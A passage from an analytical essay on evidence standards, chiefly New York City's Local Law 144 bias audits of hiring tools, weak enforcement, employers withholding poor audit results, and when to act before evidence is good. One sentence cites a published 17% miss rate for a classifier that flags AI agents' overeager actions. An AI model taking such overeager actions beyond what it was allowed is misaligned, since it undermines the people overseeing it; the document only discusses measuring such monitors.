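The agency would also have struggled with a proof drill. Its complaint records often omitted the problem or how staff had resolved it, and most of the test calls weren't recorded as complaints about hiring tools. An investigator who asked what had happened to one of these complaints might have found no trace of it.

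The sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it. In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency cited limited resources rather than a lack of authority, which makes the Comptroller's reading more likely.

### Fairness, effects and other cities

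Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed its audit from its website before their study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They couldn't find out why the employer removed the audit, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

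Employers have a clear reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, whereas the maximum fine for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The law also lets employers omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they did so for about 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous applicants. So nine out of 386 can't be used as an estimate for hiring tools in the city, and it is probably too favourable.

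No one knows whether the law reduced discrimination. There are no audits from before 2023 to compare with the later ones, and the city keeps no central register that would let researchers follow the same tool from year to year. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. If true, this is evidence that the law changed at least one employer's behaviour. That employer's applicants might be better or worse off, depending on whether the people who replaced the software were less biased than it was, and the law doesn't require audits of people.

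The sources' interests matter less here than in a company's report on its own product. The Comptroller's office doesn't run the city agency, and Wright and colleagues gave employers a chance to correct mistakes. But two of the accounts of the Comptroller's audit come from firms that advise clients. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which offers help with bias audits and would gain if employers expected stricter enforcement, so their forecast that enforcement will tighten deserves more caution than their summary of the findings.

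Some independent signs support the forecast. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and predicts more aggressive enforcement in general. The Comptroller's findings cover enforcement only up to June 2025 and may already be out of date. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

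Another city can learn most from the features of the law that produced null compliance. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by the purpose of the software, so that employers can't escape it by describing their decisions differently. They also recommend requiring employers to file audits in a common register. Their explanation could be tested where a law covers every tool that scores applicants. If it is right, a missing audit from an employer known to use such a tool should be much stronger evidence of a violation.

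Applying the eight questions leaves these claims standing or fallen:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A city can get some employers to post bias audits | Supported | Researchers found them on employers' websites |
| Most employers in the 2023 sample broke the law | Unsupported | Nobody knows how many the law covered |
| Few complaints show that employers comply | Unsupported | Most test calls never reached the agency |
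| The city's enforcement was weak up to June 2025 | Well supported | The hotline lost complaints, and auditors found problems the agency had missed |
| Hiring tools in New York are mostly fair | Unsupported | Employers can withhold bad results |
| The law reduced discrimination | Unknown | There is no comparison |
| Requiring employers to post audits is enough to let the public check compliance | Refuted | New York required it, and the public couldn't |
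| Audit laws don't work | Unsupported | The evidence concerns one law with an unusually large loophole |

### Would a strict standard discourage disclosure?

A company might publish nothing if it expects readers to pick apart every figure. Local Law 144 gives this objection some support, since employers withheld audits they had already paid for. But the risk of a lawsuit probably deterred them, and a reader who declines to write "reduced" doesn't create that risk.

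Lax reading can also discourage disclosure. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate for its classifier on overeager actions. If customers accept a competitor's claim that its monitor is "highly effective", Anthropic looks worse for having published a number, and its managers may leave it out next time. Under the eight questions, a company that publishes a mediocre catch rate can make a stronger claim than one that publishes none, so it has a reason to publish.

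Even a small bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting 20 bad refunds in an afternoon, though small organisations have more reason to object to the work. If the reviewers catch 12, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but the bank would learn more about its reviewers from it than from a year of approval rates.

Some organisations will still stay silent because lawyers and journalists also read their reports. Regulators could let them show sensitive results to an outside reviewer in confidence, and lawmakers could limit the use of voluntarily published test results in court. Wright and colleagues point out that no such protection exists for employers who post bias audits. Any protection would have to cover only the act of publishing, not the discrimination itself, or an employer could post a very poor ratio and keep using the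 tool without legal risk.

### Does waiting for better evidence delay action?

People often have to act before good evidence exists. New York was the first jurisdiction to require such audits, so it had no earlier law to learn from. Requiring proof under "conditions C" would have prevented anyone from going first.

The eight questions restrict what people may claim, but a claim too weak to publish as a finding can still be strong enough to act on. Suppose an approval step would cost a bank $2,000 a month in staff time, and the bank thinks the step has a 30% chance of preventing $10,000 a month in losses and a 70% chance of doing nothing. The expected saving is $3,000 a month, so the bank should adopt the step even though it believes the step probably won't work. Its managers would be wrong, however, to announce that the step prevents losses.

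How much evidence to require before acting depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Adding an approval step is usually easy to reverse. Removing human approval from payments because one company's classifier outperformed its testers could cause unrecoverable losses, so a bank should want a seeded test on its own payments first. Vasey and colleagues similarly adjust their requirements to the stage of research, treating comparison groups as optional in early studies of medical AI, when the aim is to find safety problems and prepare for a larger trial.

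Acting early can also destroy the evidence. Once every branch has the approval step, the bank has no branches left to compare, and once a law is in force, nobody can collect the earlier hiring data. These losses are easy to prevent if people plan for them in time. The bank can introduce the step to branches in a random order over three months, and a city can require employers to submit a year of past selection rates with their first audit.
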